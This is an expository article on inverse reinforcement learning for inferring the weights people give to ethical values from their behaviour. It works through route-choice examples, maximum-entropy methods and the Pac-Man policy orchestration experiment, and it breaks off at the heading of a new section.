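# Recovering the Weights People Place on Ethical Values from Their Behavior

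## How behavior can reveal the weights behind it

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step a program takes, and the program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer has a record of someone's behavior, assumes it is the best or nearly the best behavior for some unknown reward, and tries to find that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

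Some researchers have since applied these methods to ethical values. They assume that a person cares about several values, each with its own reward, and acts on a weighted sum of those rewards. If the observer already knows the reward for each value in a given situation, the only unknowns are the weights, which are the rates at which the person gives up one value for another.

People make such trades all the time but can rarely state the rate. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. Surveys are an alternative, but Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that surveys need too much human moderation to scale.

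### The formal setting

The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (the stretch of road a car is on), actions (which road to take next) and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of the states and actions that result from following a policy. The person or simulated agent who produces it is the demonstrator, which many papers call the "expert".

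A standard Markov decision process has a single reward. In a multi-objective Markov decision process each action earns several, and in the work on ethical values each of these belongs to a named value. A value reward Rᵢ(s,a) is a number, for state s and action a, that measures how far the action promotes value i. Adding up each value reward along a trajectory gives a return vector, with one total per value. For a policy that involves chance, the return vector holds the expected totals. (Many authors also discount, meaning that they shrink a reward the later it comes. The argument is the same with or without it.)

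Return vectors do not rank themselves. One trajectory may do better on safety and another on speed, and choosing between them requires some way of turning several numbers into one. Linear scalarization does this by multiplying each reward by a weight and adding up:

R(s,a) = w₁R₁(s,a) + … + wₘRₘ(s,a)

The list (w₁, …, wₘ) is the weight vector. Weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them along the trajectory gives the same number as totaling each reward along the trajectory first and then weighting the totals. A planner can therefore treat the weighted sum as a single reward and use any standard method to find the best policy for it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) credits Ng and Russell with the argument that linear rewards are generally sufficient, because any nonlinearity can go into the individual rewards instead of the way they combine. It is harder to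 say whether this holds for ethical values.

### What a single choice proves

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain their model with a driver who has two routes to the same destination. One is a short trip through a congested city centre and burns a lot of fuel. The other takes the highway, which is slightly slower but burns much less. They measure efficiency as negative travel time and sustainability as negative fuel consumption, so numbers closer to zero are better. With efficiency listed first, the city route has the return vector (-1.8, -2.0) and the highway has (-2.1, -1.2).

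A driver with weights (2, 1) counts efficiency double. For her, the city route scores 2 × (-1.8) + 1 × (-2.0) = -5.6 and the highway scores 2 × (-2.1) + 1 × (-1.2) = -5.4, so she takes the highway. Although the highway is slower and she weights speed more heavily, it saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time. A person's choice therefore depends on the sizes of the differences between the options as well as the order of their weights.

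Now run it backwards. An observer sees her take the highway and knows both return vectors but not the weights. If she always takes the better route, only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both changes no ranking, and the observer may as well scale them to sum to one. Write w for the efficiency weight and 1 - w for the sustainability weight. The highway costs her 0.3 on efficiency and gains her 0.8 on sustainability, so it is the better route when

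0.8(1 - w) > 0.3w, that is, when w < 8/11, or about 0.73.

The choice proves only that the driver's weight on time is at most 8/11. That range includes the true value, 2/3, but also 0.02, the weight of somebody who hardly cares about time. Watching longer does not narrow the range, because a driver who always takes the better route will take the highway every morning.

### More routes, tighter bounds

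What does help is a wider choice. Suppose that the driver has three more roads available, with the made-up totals in the table.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Best of the five when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | -1.8 | -2.0 | above 0.83 |
| Ring road | -1.9 | -1.5 | between 0.60 and 0.83 |
| Riverside road | -2.0 | -1.4 | never |
| Highway | -2.1 | -1.2 | below 0.60 |
| Long detour | -2.2 | -1.9 | never |

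With these roads open, the driver whose w is 2/3 takes the ring road instead of the highway. The observer learns more from this choice because it bounds her weight on both sides. If a driver stays on the highway, the observer can now infer that her w is below 0.60, rather than only below 0.73. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* bases its fitting procedure on this geometry. Each time a person prefers one trajectory to another, the procedure discards every weight vector that would have ranked the two the other way, so the region of remaining candidates shrinks.

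The two routes marked "never" fail for different reasons. The long detour is slower than the ring road and burns more fuel, so nobody who cares about time and fuel has a reason to take it. The other four routes are Pareto-optimal. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. This is a weak standard, and Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a Pareto-optimal solution can still be unacceptable on one critical objective. The city route is an example because it burns the most fuel of the five.

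The riverside road is Pareto-optimal too. It is faster than the highway and cleaner than the ring road, yet for every w at least one of those two beats it. The city centre, the ring road and the highway make up the convex coverage set, the Pareto-optimal policies that are best for at least one weight vector. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls nearly the same set the "scalarized front" and notes that linear weights can recover every Pareto-optimal policy when the frontier is convex. When it is not, some sensible behavior, such as preferring the riverside road, is not optimal under any linear weights.

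### Matching the demonstrator's totals

A realistic problem has thousands of states and far too many policies to list in a table, so the observer needs a procedure. Ng and Russell first characterized all the rewards for which an observed policy is optimal and found a great many, a problem they called degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. To pick one reward from the set, they proposed heuristics that favor the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

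A rule of this kind can give the wrong answer. The highway's lead over the city on the two original routes is 0.8 - 1.1w, which is largest at w = 0 when the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Under the rule, the driver would therefore appear to care only about fuel, when in fact she gives time twice as much weight as fuel.

Abbeel and Ng aimed instead for a program that performs as well as the demonstrator, which they saw does not require knowing the demonstrator's reward. Their demonstrator maximizes a weighted sum of known features, which correspond to the value rewards here. Examples of these features are being in the right-hand lane and having just hit another car. Write μ(π) for the expected feature totals of a policy π, and w for the weights. The policy's worth is then w · μ(π), the sum of each total times its weight. If a learned policy's totals are within a distance ε of the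 demonstrator's, the two policies differ in worth by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to one or less, so the observer does not need to know the true weights.

To find such a policy, their algorithm starts with a collection containing one arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. First, it computes the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin. Then it computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that it always stops, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states.

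The method outputs a collection of policies, each with the weights that produced it. The designer can inspect them and choose one, or mix several by picking one at random at the start of each run, so that the average totals come as close as possible to the demonstrator's. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as learning a set of possible weight vectors and leaving the choice to a person.

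Running the algorithm by hand on the two routes shows how little the guarantee covers the weights. Suppose the demonstrator always takes the highway and the starting policy is the city route. In the simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two versions, the first weight vector is the demonstrator's totals minus the starting policy's, (-2.1, -1.2) - (-1.8, -2.0) = (-0.3, 0.8). Under those weights the highway scores higher, its totals match the demonstrator's exactly, and the algorithm stops. The learned behavior is perfect, but the learned weights describe a driver who would rather arrive late, while the real driver's weights are (2, 1).

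Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Its guarantee depends only on matching the totals.

Their own experiment shows the same thing on a larger scale. They built a highway simulator in which the learner's car moves at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The features recorded the car's position across the road and the distance to the nearest car in its lane, fifteen features in all. One of the authors then drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all, and after that preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road. The "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. Another style kept to the middle lane and ignored everyone else. After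 thirty rounds of the algorithm the authors picked a policy for each style by inspection, and in every case it reproduced the style. These are some of the weights behind the chosen policies:

| Style | Collision | Off road, left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | -0.0767 | -0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | -0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | -0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | -0.0056 |
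| Middle lane | 0.0094 | -0.0108 | -0.2765 | 0.8126 | -0.5099 | -0.0154 |

Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense. This is true of the large ones: collisions have a negative weight for the nice driver and a positive weight for the nasty one. The finer differences are less trustworthy. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the two weights differ by only one ten-thousandth. For the middle-lane driver, the right lane is penalized nearly twice as much as the left, although the description of the style gives no reason for this and the demonstrator never entered either lane. These problems don't harm the driving, but they would mislead anyone who read the table as an account of what the driver cared about.

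### When people do not always choose the same way

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator never makes mistakes, but real drivers vary. Suppose ours takes the highway most days and the city route on the others. If she always took the better route, this could happen only when the two were exactly tied, at w = 8/11. The strict model would therefore wrongly infer the same weight for a driver who takes the city route once a year and one who takes it every other day.

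The remedy is to make the better route more likely but not certain. In the most common version, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(reward), the exponential of its weighted total. For the driver with w = 2/3, the city route is worth -1.867 and the highway -1.800. The difference is 0.067, so the odds in favor of the highway are exp(0.067), or about 1.07 to 1, and she takes it 51.7% of the time.

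Now the frequency of each choice gives information about w that a single choice lacks. Lapses, which were only a nuisance under the strict model, help identify w because their frequency depends on it. In general, the logarithm of the odds of taking the highway is 0.8 - 1.1w, so a driver with no interest in time (w = 0) takes it on 69% of days and one with no interest in fuel (w = 1) on 43%. Each frequency in between corresponds to exactly one w. If an observer counts 60%, w is about 0.36.

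Estimating w this way takes many trips, however. With a hundred trips, the standard error of the frequency is about five percentage points, which on this pair of routes corresponds to about 0.18 in w.

The scale of the weights can also matter. A driver who always takes the better route makes the same choices with weights (2, 1) as with (2/3, 1/3). For a driver who chooses by exponentials, scale changes how often she takes each route. With (2, 1), the gap between the routes is 0.2 and she takes the highway 55.0% of the time; with (20, 10), she takes it 88% of the time. The ratio of the weights still expresses the trade-off, but their overall size now expresses how consistent she is. An observer who requires the weights to sum to one therefore also assumes a level of consistency, and a wrong assumption distorts the estimated trade-off. If the true weights are (2, 1), that observer will read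 the 55.0% as w = 0.55 when it ought to be 0.67. If they are (20, 10), no w between 0 and 1 yields a frequency as high as 88%, and the closest fit is w = 0. The driver then appears to care only about fuel, although she gives time twice the weight of fuel and is merely more consistent than the observer assumed.

### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this kind of probabilistic choice on a principled footing. They started from a gap in Abbeel and Ng's method: many different mixtures of policies can match the demonstrator's totals, and nothing in the method selects one of them. Ziebart and colleagues looked instead at probability distributions over whole paths and asked which distribution, among all those whose expected totals equal the observed ones, builds in the fewest further preferences. Entropy measures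 how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so the answer is the distribution with the greatest entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, as on a road map, it takes the exponential form:

P(τ) = exp(w · R(τ)) / Z

Here R(τ) is the return vector of trajectory τ, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal weighted totals are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability falls exponentially as its weighted total decreases.

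Fitting the weights means finding the ones that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Each adjustment moves the weights in the direction of the difference between the demonstrator's average totals and the totals the model predicts with its current weights.

On the two routes the arithmetic fits in a paragraph. Say the observer has recorded a hundred trips, sixty by the highway. The average totals are -1.98 for efficiency and -1.52 for sustainability. Start the fit from weights (2, 1), for which the model predicts the highway 55.0% of the time and totals of -1.965 and -1.560. The gap is -0.015 on efficiency and +0.040 on sustainability. The real driver gave up a little more time and saved a little more fuel than predicted, so the fit lowers the efficiency weight slightly and raises the sustainability weight. Repeating the step closes the gap at weights of roughly (1.92, 1.23), where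 the model predicts 60%. (A different start would have led to a different pair, because one frequency cannot pin down two numbers. A network with many routes supplies more equations, though not always enough of them.)

When the gap is zero, the totals match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee still holds. The maximum-entropy model also replaces a collection of policies, from which someone has to choose, with a single distribution fitted by maximum likelihood.

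Predicting the feature totals takes the most computation, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues developed an algorithm that avoids listing every path. It first works backward from the ends of the paths, computing for each state the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all the paths that could follow. It then works forward from the start, spreading probability over the network to find the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and adding the results gives the predicted totals.

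Applying the exponential to whole paths, rather than to each action separately as some earlier models did, also affects the weights. If three equally good paths lead from A to B and two of them begin with the same turn, an action-by-action model splits the probability evenly at the first junction. It gives the path with its own first turn 50% and the other two 25% each, while the path model gives each of them a third. If drivers use all three equally, fitting the action-by-action model to their behavior would distort the weights, because with accurate weights it would predict that half of them take the path with its own first turn.

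Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving over twelve weeks. They mapped the traces onto a network of over 300,000 road segments and described routes with 22 features, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns. They fitted one set of weights for all the drivers on a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the rest from where each trip began and ended. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. The prediction matched at least nine-tenths of the distance on 53% of the trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model.

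These are respectable gains on messy data, but they are stronger evidence that the model predicts routes well than that it recovers drivers' true weights. Nobody knows how averse a Pittsburgh cab driver really is to left turns, so the fitted weights could not be checked against the true ones, and inaccurate weights can predict routes nearly as well.

### When the features are ethical values

The math changes very little when the features are named values, with value rewards replacing lane positions and left turns. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fit their weights with a version of the maximum-entropy method. At each step, they compare how often the demonstrator and the model take each action in each state, multiply the differences by the value rewards, and adjust the weights accordingly.

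More recent papers interpret the weights differently. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls them an individual's preferences. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) attributes the wide use of linear weights partly to their interpretability as a guide to the relative importance of objectives. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the weight on the right lane was a means to an end, and an odd value did no harm as long as the car drove well. A weight on sustainability, however, describes what a person cares about. Other people may repeat it, compare it with someone else's, or give it to a machine that will act on her behalf in a city where she has never driven. There, different weights that fitted her old behavior equally well may lead to different choices. Performance close to the demonstrator's is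 therefore no longer enough, because the weights themselves have to be right, which Abbeel and Ng did not promise.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that no weight is negative, which suits this reading. A person can be indifferent to a value but cannot want less of it. This assumption seems reasonable in most settings, and it would have ruled out the (-0.3, 0.8) from the hand calculation. But it would also rule out the weights that correctly described the nasty driver, whose positive weight on collisions amounts to a negative weight on safety. They concede that people may not actually use a weighted sum to reason about right and wrong. They hypothesize only that a weighted sum can represent the outcomes of such reasoning precisely enough, and they leave testing this on real people to later work.

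Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the statement that the driver finds efficiency twice as important as sustainability depends on how the two were measured. Suppose her weights are 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability. If fuel is recorded in units half the size, every sustainability score doubles, and the same choices give weights of 2 and 0.5. Her efficiency weight, scaled so that the two sum to one, rises from 0.67 to 0.80, although nothing about her has changed. Two people's weights are therefore comparable only if both refer to the same grounding, the set of value rewards that defines what the named values mean in one domain. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone shares one grounding and that only the weights vary. If two drivers mean different things by sustainability, the method will record that difference in meaning as a difference in how much they care about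 it.

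## Pac-Man: switching between an ethical policy and a task policy

Researchers don't know the true weights of Pittsburgh's cab drivers, but in a computer game they can specify the demonstrator's reward, generate demonstrations from it and check whether the method recovers the same weights. Noothigattu and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, had what they needed for such a check in their 2018 Pac-Man experiment, although checking weights was not their main purpose. They wanted an agent that plays for points while respecting a norm it has to learn from examples.

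In their design, policy orchestration, the agent learns one policy that maximizes the game's score and another that follows the norm in the examples. An orchestrator then selects which policy makes the next move at every step. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019), a shorter account by the same authors, reports the same experiment with the same numbers.

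### A norm against eating ghosts

Pac-Man moves through a maze and wins by eating all 97 dots. Each dot earns 10 points and a win earns 500. Colliding with a ghost ends the game and loses 500 points, and every step loses 1. The maze also has two capsules. Eating one makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each.

The norm is that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts. It has no moral importance of its own, but it conflicts with getting a high score, as a real ethical norm might conflict with a task. Noothigattu and colleagues put the highest possible score at 2170, including 800 points for eating four ghosts, and at 1370 for a player who eats none.

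The authors would have preferred human demonstrations but generated 100 synthetic ones. They trained a player on the game's rewards plus a penalty of 1000 for eating a ghost, then gave each move a 3% chance of being random to imitate human error. The demonstrator's true reward for eating a ghost was therefore 200 - 1000 = -800, and its other rewards were the same as the game's.

They inferred a reward from these games with Abbeel and Ng's method, using four features: the number of dots eaten in a step, the number of ghosts eaten, whether Pac-Man won and whether he lost. No feature represents the one-point penalty per step. They then trained the constraint policy on the inferred reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Over 100 games, it averaged 1268.52 points and 0.03 ghosts eaten per game, or about three ghosts in total.

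The reward policy came from reinforcement learning on the game's own points. It averaged 1675.86 points over 100 games, with a best score of 2144.

Noothigattu and colleagues give three reasons for switching between policies instead of always using the constraint policy, which is the safer of the two. People may be good at showing what not to do without being good at the task, and demonstrations of some situations may be too dangerous or costly to collect. They also hope that an agent that switches will find combinations better than anything in the demonstrations. The experiment hardly tests the first two reasons. Its demonstrator had trained on the game's points and played well, and the constraint policy already reaches 93% of the highest score possible without eating ghosts, so the reward policy could add at most about 100 points a game without breaking the norm.

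### Checking the recovered weights

As a sanity check, Noothigattu and colleagues also applied the method to 100 games played by the reward policy. The true weights for a dot, a win, a ghost and a loss are (10, 500, 200, -500). The recovered weights were in the proportions (2.44, 138.80, 282.49, -949.17). Taken literally, these make a ghost worth about twice as much as a win, when a win is actually worth two and a half ghosts. The authors call the two sets almost equivalent in terms of their optimal policies, but they don't report a score for a player trained on the recovered weights.

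There is a good argument for their claim, though they do not spell it out. Every finished game ends in exactly one win or one loss, so adding the same number to the weights on winning and losing changes every game's total equally and leaves the ranking of games the same. With discounting this is only roughly true, because the timing of the ending also matters. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either. We can therefore scale each recovered set of weights until winning is worth 1000 more than losing, as in the real game, and then shift the weights on winning and losing to 500 and -500. The table shows the weights adjusted this way for the sanity check and for the demonstrations of the norm.

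| Event | Score player, true | Score player, recovered | Norm-abiding player, true | Norm-abiding player, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 10 | 2.2 | 10 | 9.8 |
| Ghost | 200 | 260 | -800 | -3354 |
| Win | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Loss | -500 | -500 | -500 | -500 |

For the score player, the recovered weights no longer reverse the order of ghosts and winning, but the ghost weight is still 30% too high and the dot weight is less than a quarter of its true value. The low dot weight matters mainly when Pac-Man might lose with most of the dots uneaten, because a winner eats all 97 dots whatever they are worth. Near the start of a game, losing forfeits up to 1970 points, so chasing a ghost for 200 points is worth about a 10% risk of losing under the true weights and about a 21% risk under the recovered ones. Near the end, the figures are 20% and 26%. The description "almost equivalent"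 is therefore probably fair for the last stretch of a game but doubtful for the opening.

The demonstrations of the norm gave raw weights in the proportions (2.84, 55.07, -970.59, -234.34). Noothigattu and colleagues consider it evident from these weights that the method has learned that eating ghosts strongly violates the norm. The sign is right, and the method also recovers the value of a dot relative to a win almost perfectly, but the penalty for eating a ghost is about four times too large. The demonstrator would have eaten a ghost if that were the only way to turn a loss into a win, because it would gain 1000 from the win and lose 800 from the ghost. A player with the recovered weights would lose the game instead.

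A player who almost never eats ghosts shows that the penalty is large enough to deter him, but not how large it is, because any larger penalty would have produced nearly the same hundred games. The same problem arises with the driver who takes the highway every morning.

### How the orchestrator chooses

The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards are unknown and depend on the situation. Here the options are the two policies, and the only inputs describing the situation are a constant and Pac-Man's distance from the closest scared ghost. The algorithm models each policy's reward as a linear function of these two inputs and learns the coefficients.

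The algorithm chooses between the policies by Thompson sampling. For each policy, it keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the possible coefficients. At every step it draws one set of coefficients at random from each distribution, uses them to predict each policy's payoff, and lets the policy with the higher prediction make the move. It then observes the actual payoff and updates that policy's distribution. The draws vary widely while there is little evidence, so both policies get tried. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less, and the algorithm nearly always picks the better policy for the situation.

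The payoff after a move from state s to state s′ is

λ[r_C + γV_C(s′)] + (1 - λ)[r_R + γV_R(s′)]

Here r_R is the game points the move earned, and r_C is its reward under the weights recovered from the demonstrations. V_R(s′) is the expected total of game points from the new state onward under the reward policy, and V_C(s′) is the expected total of recovered reward from that state under the constraint policy. The V terms, discounted by γ, are included because a move that earns nothing now may lead to a large gain or a violation later.

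The formula is a linear scalarization with weights λ and 1 - λ, but the user chooses λ. At λ = 0 the orchestrator should always play the reward policy, and at λ = 1 always the constraint policy. The method thus recovers the four weights inside the constraint reward and leaves open the weight between the norm and the score. Two of the authors, Francesca Rossi and Nicholas Mattei, raised the matter directly in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018), where they ask how to decide the relative weight of subjective preferences and ethical boundaries. Both accounts of the Pac-Man experiment leave learning λ from demonstrations to future work. (Other researchers learn such trade-offs by asking people to compare outcomes.)

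A value of λ also means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the recovered reward, which behavior does not determine under this method. Noothigattu and colleagues scaled the raw weights so that their absolute values add up to about the same total as those of the game's weights, giving roughly (2.7, 52.8, -930, -224.5). This convention is reasonable, but it does not make λ = 0.5 mean equal concern for the norm and the score.

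### The jump between 0.215 and 0.22

For each value of λ, Noothigattu and colleagues trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it on another 100. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was at most 0.215 and almost none when it was above 0.22.

A rough calculation explains why there is a threshold. Eating a ghost earns 200 in the game and costs 930 in the rescaled constraint reward. Counting only these immediate rewards, eating pays when

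200(1 - λ) > 930λ, that is, when λ < 200/1130, or about 0.18.

The change is abrupt because every ghost is worth the same points and carries the same penalty, so once the weighted penalty outweighs the points for one ghost, it does so for all of them. A user who would tolerate one ghost per game will therefore find hardly any value of λ that produces that result. The threshold also depends on the scale of the constraint reward. If that reward were twice as large, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 0.10.

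The estimate is somewhat low. For the threshold to fall between 0.215 and 0.22, eating a ghost would have to be worth about 255 to 262 points to the score side, instead of 200. The difference could come from the terms for future value, which the estimate omits. V_C is calculated as if the constraint policy will play the rest of the game. When the reward policy steps toward a scared ghost, V_C may therefore fall only a little, since the constraint policy would still turn away, while V_R reflects the better chance of eating the ghost. The penalty arrives only with the last step. Because the bandit fits a single straight line to each policy's payoffs, the earlier steps can tilt it toward the reward policy, and a larger λ is then needed to tilt it back.

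Other omissions have the opposite effect. An eaten ghost returns to the center of the maze in its normal state and can kill Pac-Man again, which lowers the value of eating it. The orchestrator also chooses between two policies, not directly between eating and not eating a ghost, and it often does so when no ghost is within reach. The calculation gets the threshold about right and explains the jump, but it can't reliably explain the difference between 0.18 and 0.22.

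An observer who knew both rewards could try to infer λ from the agent's play. If the agent spared the ghosts, the observer could conclude only that λ is above about 0.22, which leaves more than three-quarters of the range possible.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) reports a similar insensitivity in "Vegan Pac-Man", a variant of the same game. Neufeld writes the norm in a formal logic instead of having the agent infer it. A theorem prover checks whether the norm forbids each action, and forbidden actions incur a punishment. The agent learns about the norm and the score as two objectives and combines them either by a weighted sum or by ranking the norm above the score. Both techniques led to the same optimal policy, and Neufeld describes the punishments as effective regardless of their size. This means a designer does not have to find the right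 size, but it also makes the size harder for an observer to infer from the agent's behavior.

Neufeld also criticizes earlier work on ethical reinforcement learning, including orchestration, for giving little explanation of how or why rewards and punishments are assigned. This criticism fits the synthetic demonstrator in the Pac-Man experiment, which uses a penalty of 1000 without a justification. It fits the inference step less well, because that step derives the penalties from the demonstrations.

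### Combining policies, rewards or data

Orchestration keeps the norm and the game score separate until the agent acts. Noothigattu and colleagues describe two alternatives that combine them earlier. One is to add the recovered reward to the game's reward and learn a single policy for the sum. The other is to have the policy trained on the game's reward play many games, pool these with the norm-abiding demonstrations, infer one reward from the pool and learn a policy for it. Both would still require choosing a parameter like λ to set how much the norm and the score each count.

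They chose to combine policies because it makes the agent easier to follow. For moderate values of λ above the threshold, the orchestrator learned to play the reward policy until Pac-Man eats a capsule, switch to the constraint policy while any ghost is scared, and switch back when the effect wears off. When no ghost is scared, the agent cannot break the norm, so it can pursue reward without restriction. An observer can see which policy is in control at each step and why, since the choice depends only on the distance to a scared ghost. They concede that the two policies may remain opaque.

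In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) instead adjust the reward and train one policy. They assume that most human behavior is ethical, whatever goal it serves. Their agent receives a penalty if it is more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, and a bonus if it is less likely than people to take an action that people strongly favor. The sizes of the penalty and bonus depend on two multipliers that the designer sets, much as the user sets λ. In one test, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten grid to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying, and the task reward depends only on the milk and the number of steps. With simulated human data in which people usually comfort crying babies and avoid stepping on quiet ones, the robot learned to do both, and it comforted more babies than the simulated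 people did. Noothigattu and colleagues object that the single policy in a similar system by Wu and Lin offers no transparency. A person watching the robot turn aside cannot tell whether it is doing so for the milk or for a baby.

An advantage of combining the rewards, however, is that the best policy for a sum with positive weights on both is Pareto-optimal. Any policy that did better on one reward and no worse on the other would have a higher sum, so no such policy can exist. The designer therefore knows what a perfect learner would achieve, although in practice the learner may not find the best policy. The result also concerns the recovered reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's real one.

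Switching between two policies carries no such guarantee, even if each is the best for its own reward. Suppose a capsule lies twenty steps out of Pac-Man's way. The reward policy may fetch it because scared ghosts are worth 200 points each, and V_R includes those points even though the orchestrator will not let the policy eat the ghosts. As soon as Pac-Man eats the capsule, the orchestrator switches to the constraint policy, which leaves the ghosts alone. The agent gains only a short period of safety from the detour. If it didn't need the safety, a policy that skipped the capsule would spare just as many ghosts and score higher. Noothigattu and colleagues do not say whether their agent wastes steps in this way, but nothing in the method prevents it.

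Abbeel and Ng's way of mixing policies avoids this problem because it follows one policy for each whole run, so the average totals always lie between those of the policies in the mix. An agent that switches policies mid-game can do better than such an average, as Noothigattu and colleagues hope, but it can also do worse.

Later orchestrators still use the trade-off parameter. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks policies by their reward minus λ times an alignment cost, and compares the orchestrator's choices with those of an oracle that knows each policy's reward and cost. If the orchestrator's total shortfall against the oracle grows more slowly than the number of rounds, its average performance approaches the oracle's. But the oracle uses the same λ, so this comparison can't be used to judge whether λ was well chosen.

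In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, again including Rossi and Mattei, replaced the bandit with a psychological model of choice. In this model, a person attends to one attribute at a time, switches attention at random and builds up a preference until time runs out or one option is far enough ahead. A student choosing lunch might attend to taste 55% of the time and to health 45%. The weights are the probabilities of attending to each attribute, and the same weights can lead to different choices on different days. The model can reproduce some known departures from rational choice, such as the tendency to favor a compromise option. Glazier and colleagues report that it did better than the other orchestrators they tried. The model also changes what a recovered weight would mean, because a person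 may attend to something often without being willing to give up much for it.

### Is the constraint policy ethical?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that nothing in the Pac-Man agent's design supports calling its constraint policy ethical, although the 2019 title suggests that reading. Metanormative theory is the part of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. Knoks and Slavkovik hold that we can call a program's actions good or right only relative to a reward that represents the standard we have in mind. The game's points can represent Pac-Man's self-interest, so it makes sense to call the reward policy rational. Calling a policy moral would require a separate moral reward, which the agent lacks. Its recovered reward mixes game points with penalties for eating ghosts, so it represents neither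 morality nor self-interest. They conclude that there is no principled basis for describing the agent's behavior in moral terms. They acknowledge that Noothigattu and colleagues never call the constraint policy ethical, but they think the paper implies it.

Consistent with their description, the recovered weights on dots and wins are positive, which is why the constraint policy scores well over a thousand points. A reward that only penalized eating ghosts would give Pac-Man no reason to eat dots. This also limits the transparency that orchestration offers, because many of the constraint policy's moves simply collect dots. Someone who sees from a record that this policy was in control at some step cannot conclude that the move served the norm.

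The best reply is that we can undo the blend by subtracting the game's reward, which is known. On the scale of the table, the recovered weights for a dot, a win, a ghost and a loss are (9.8, 500, -3354, -500). Subtracting the game's weights of (10, 500, 200, -500) gives (-0.2, 0, -3554, 0). Almost nothing remains except a penalty for eating ghosts, which is the kind of separate reward that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for. The penalty is three and a half times the true value of 1000, but it applies to the right event.

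Glazier and colleagues build the subtraction into their method by holding the task reward fixed and using a maximum-entropy model to find the extra penalties that best explain the demonstrations. In their test grids, the reward is −4 for a straight move, 10 for reaching the goal and −50 for violating a constraint. The method is given the first two values and infers the third. This answers the objection to blending, but it does not establish that the penalties are moral. They might equally reflect a traffic law or a company rule.

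Knoks and Slavkovik mention another way to justify using moral terms. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, who study how rules govern groups of programs, often stipulate that certain norms are moral and then call behavior moral insofar as it complies with them. By that test the constraint policy does very well, eating 0.03 ghosts per game. Knoks and Slavkovik do not adopt this approach and doubt that it captures what philosophers mean by morality. Their doubt is reasonable, because any norm can be stipulated to be moral, including one against eating ghosts. But the stipulation is enough to determine whether the agent followed the norm, which is all that the experiment measured.

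The subtraction is the more useful reply for recovering weights, and it depends on two assumptions that happen to hold in this game. The demonstrator must care about the task exactly as much as the stated reward specifies, or we would subtract the wrong amount. The demonstrator must also be reasonably good at the task. If a human player avoided one corridor out of habit, the method could record a penalty for entering it, and we could not tell from the penalty alone whether the player had an ethical reason to avoid it.

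## Emergency and delivery robots: learning weights by asking for comparisons

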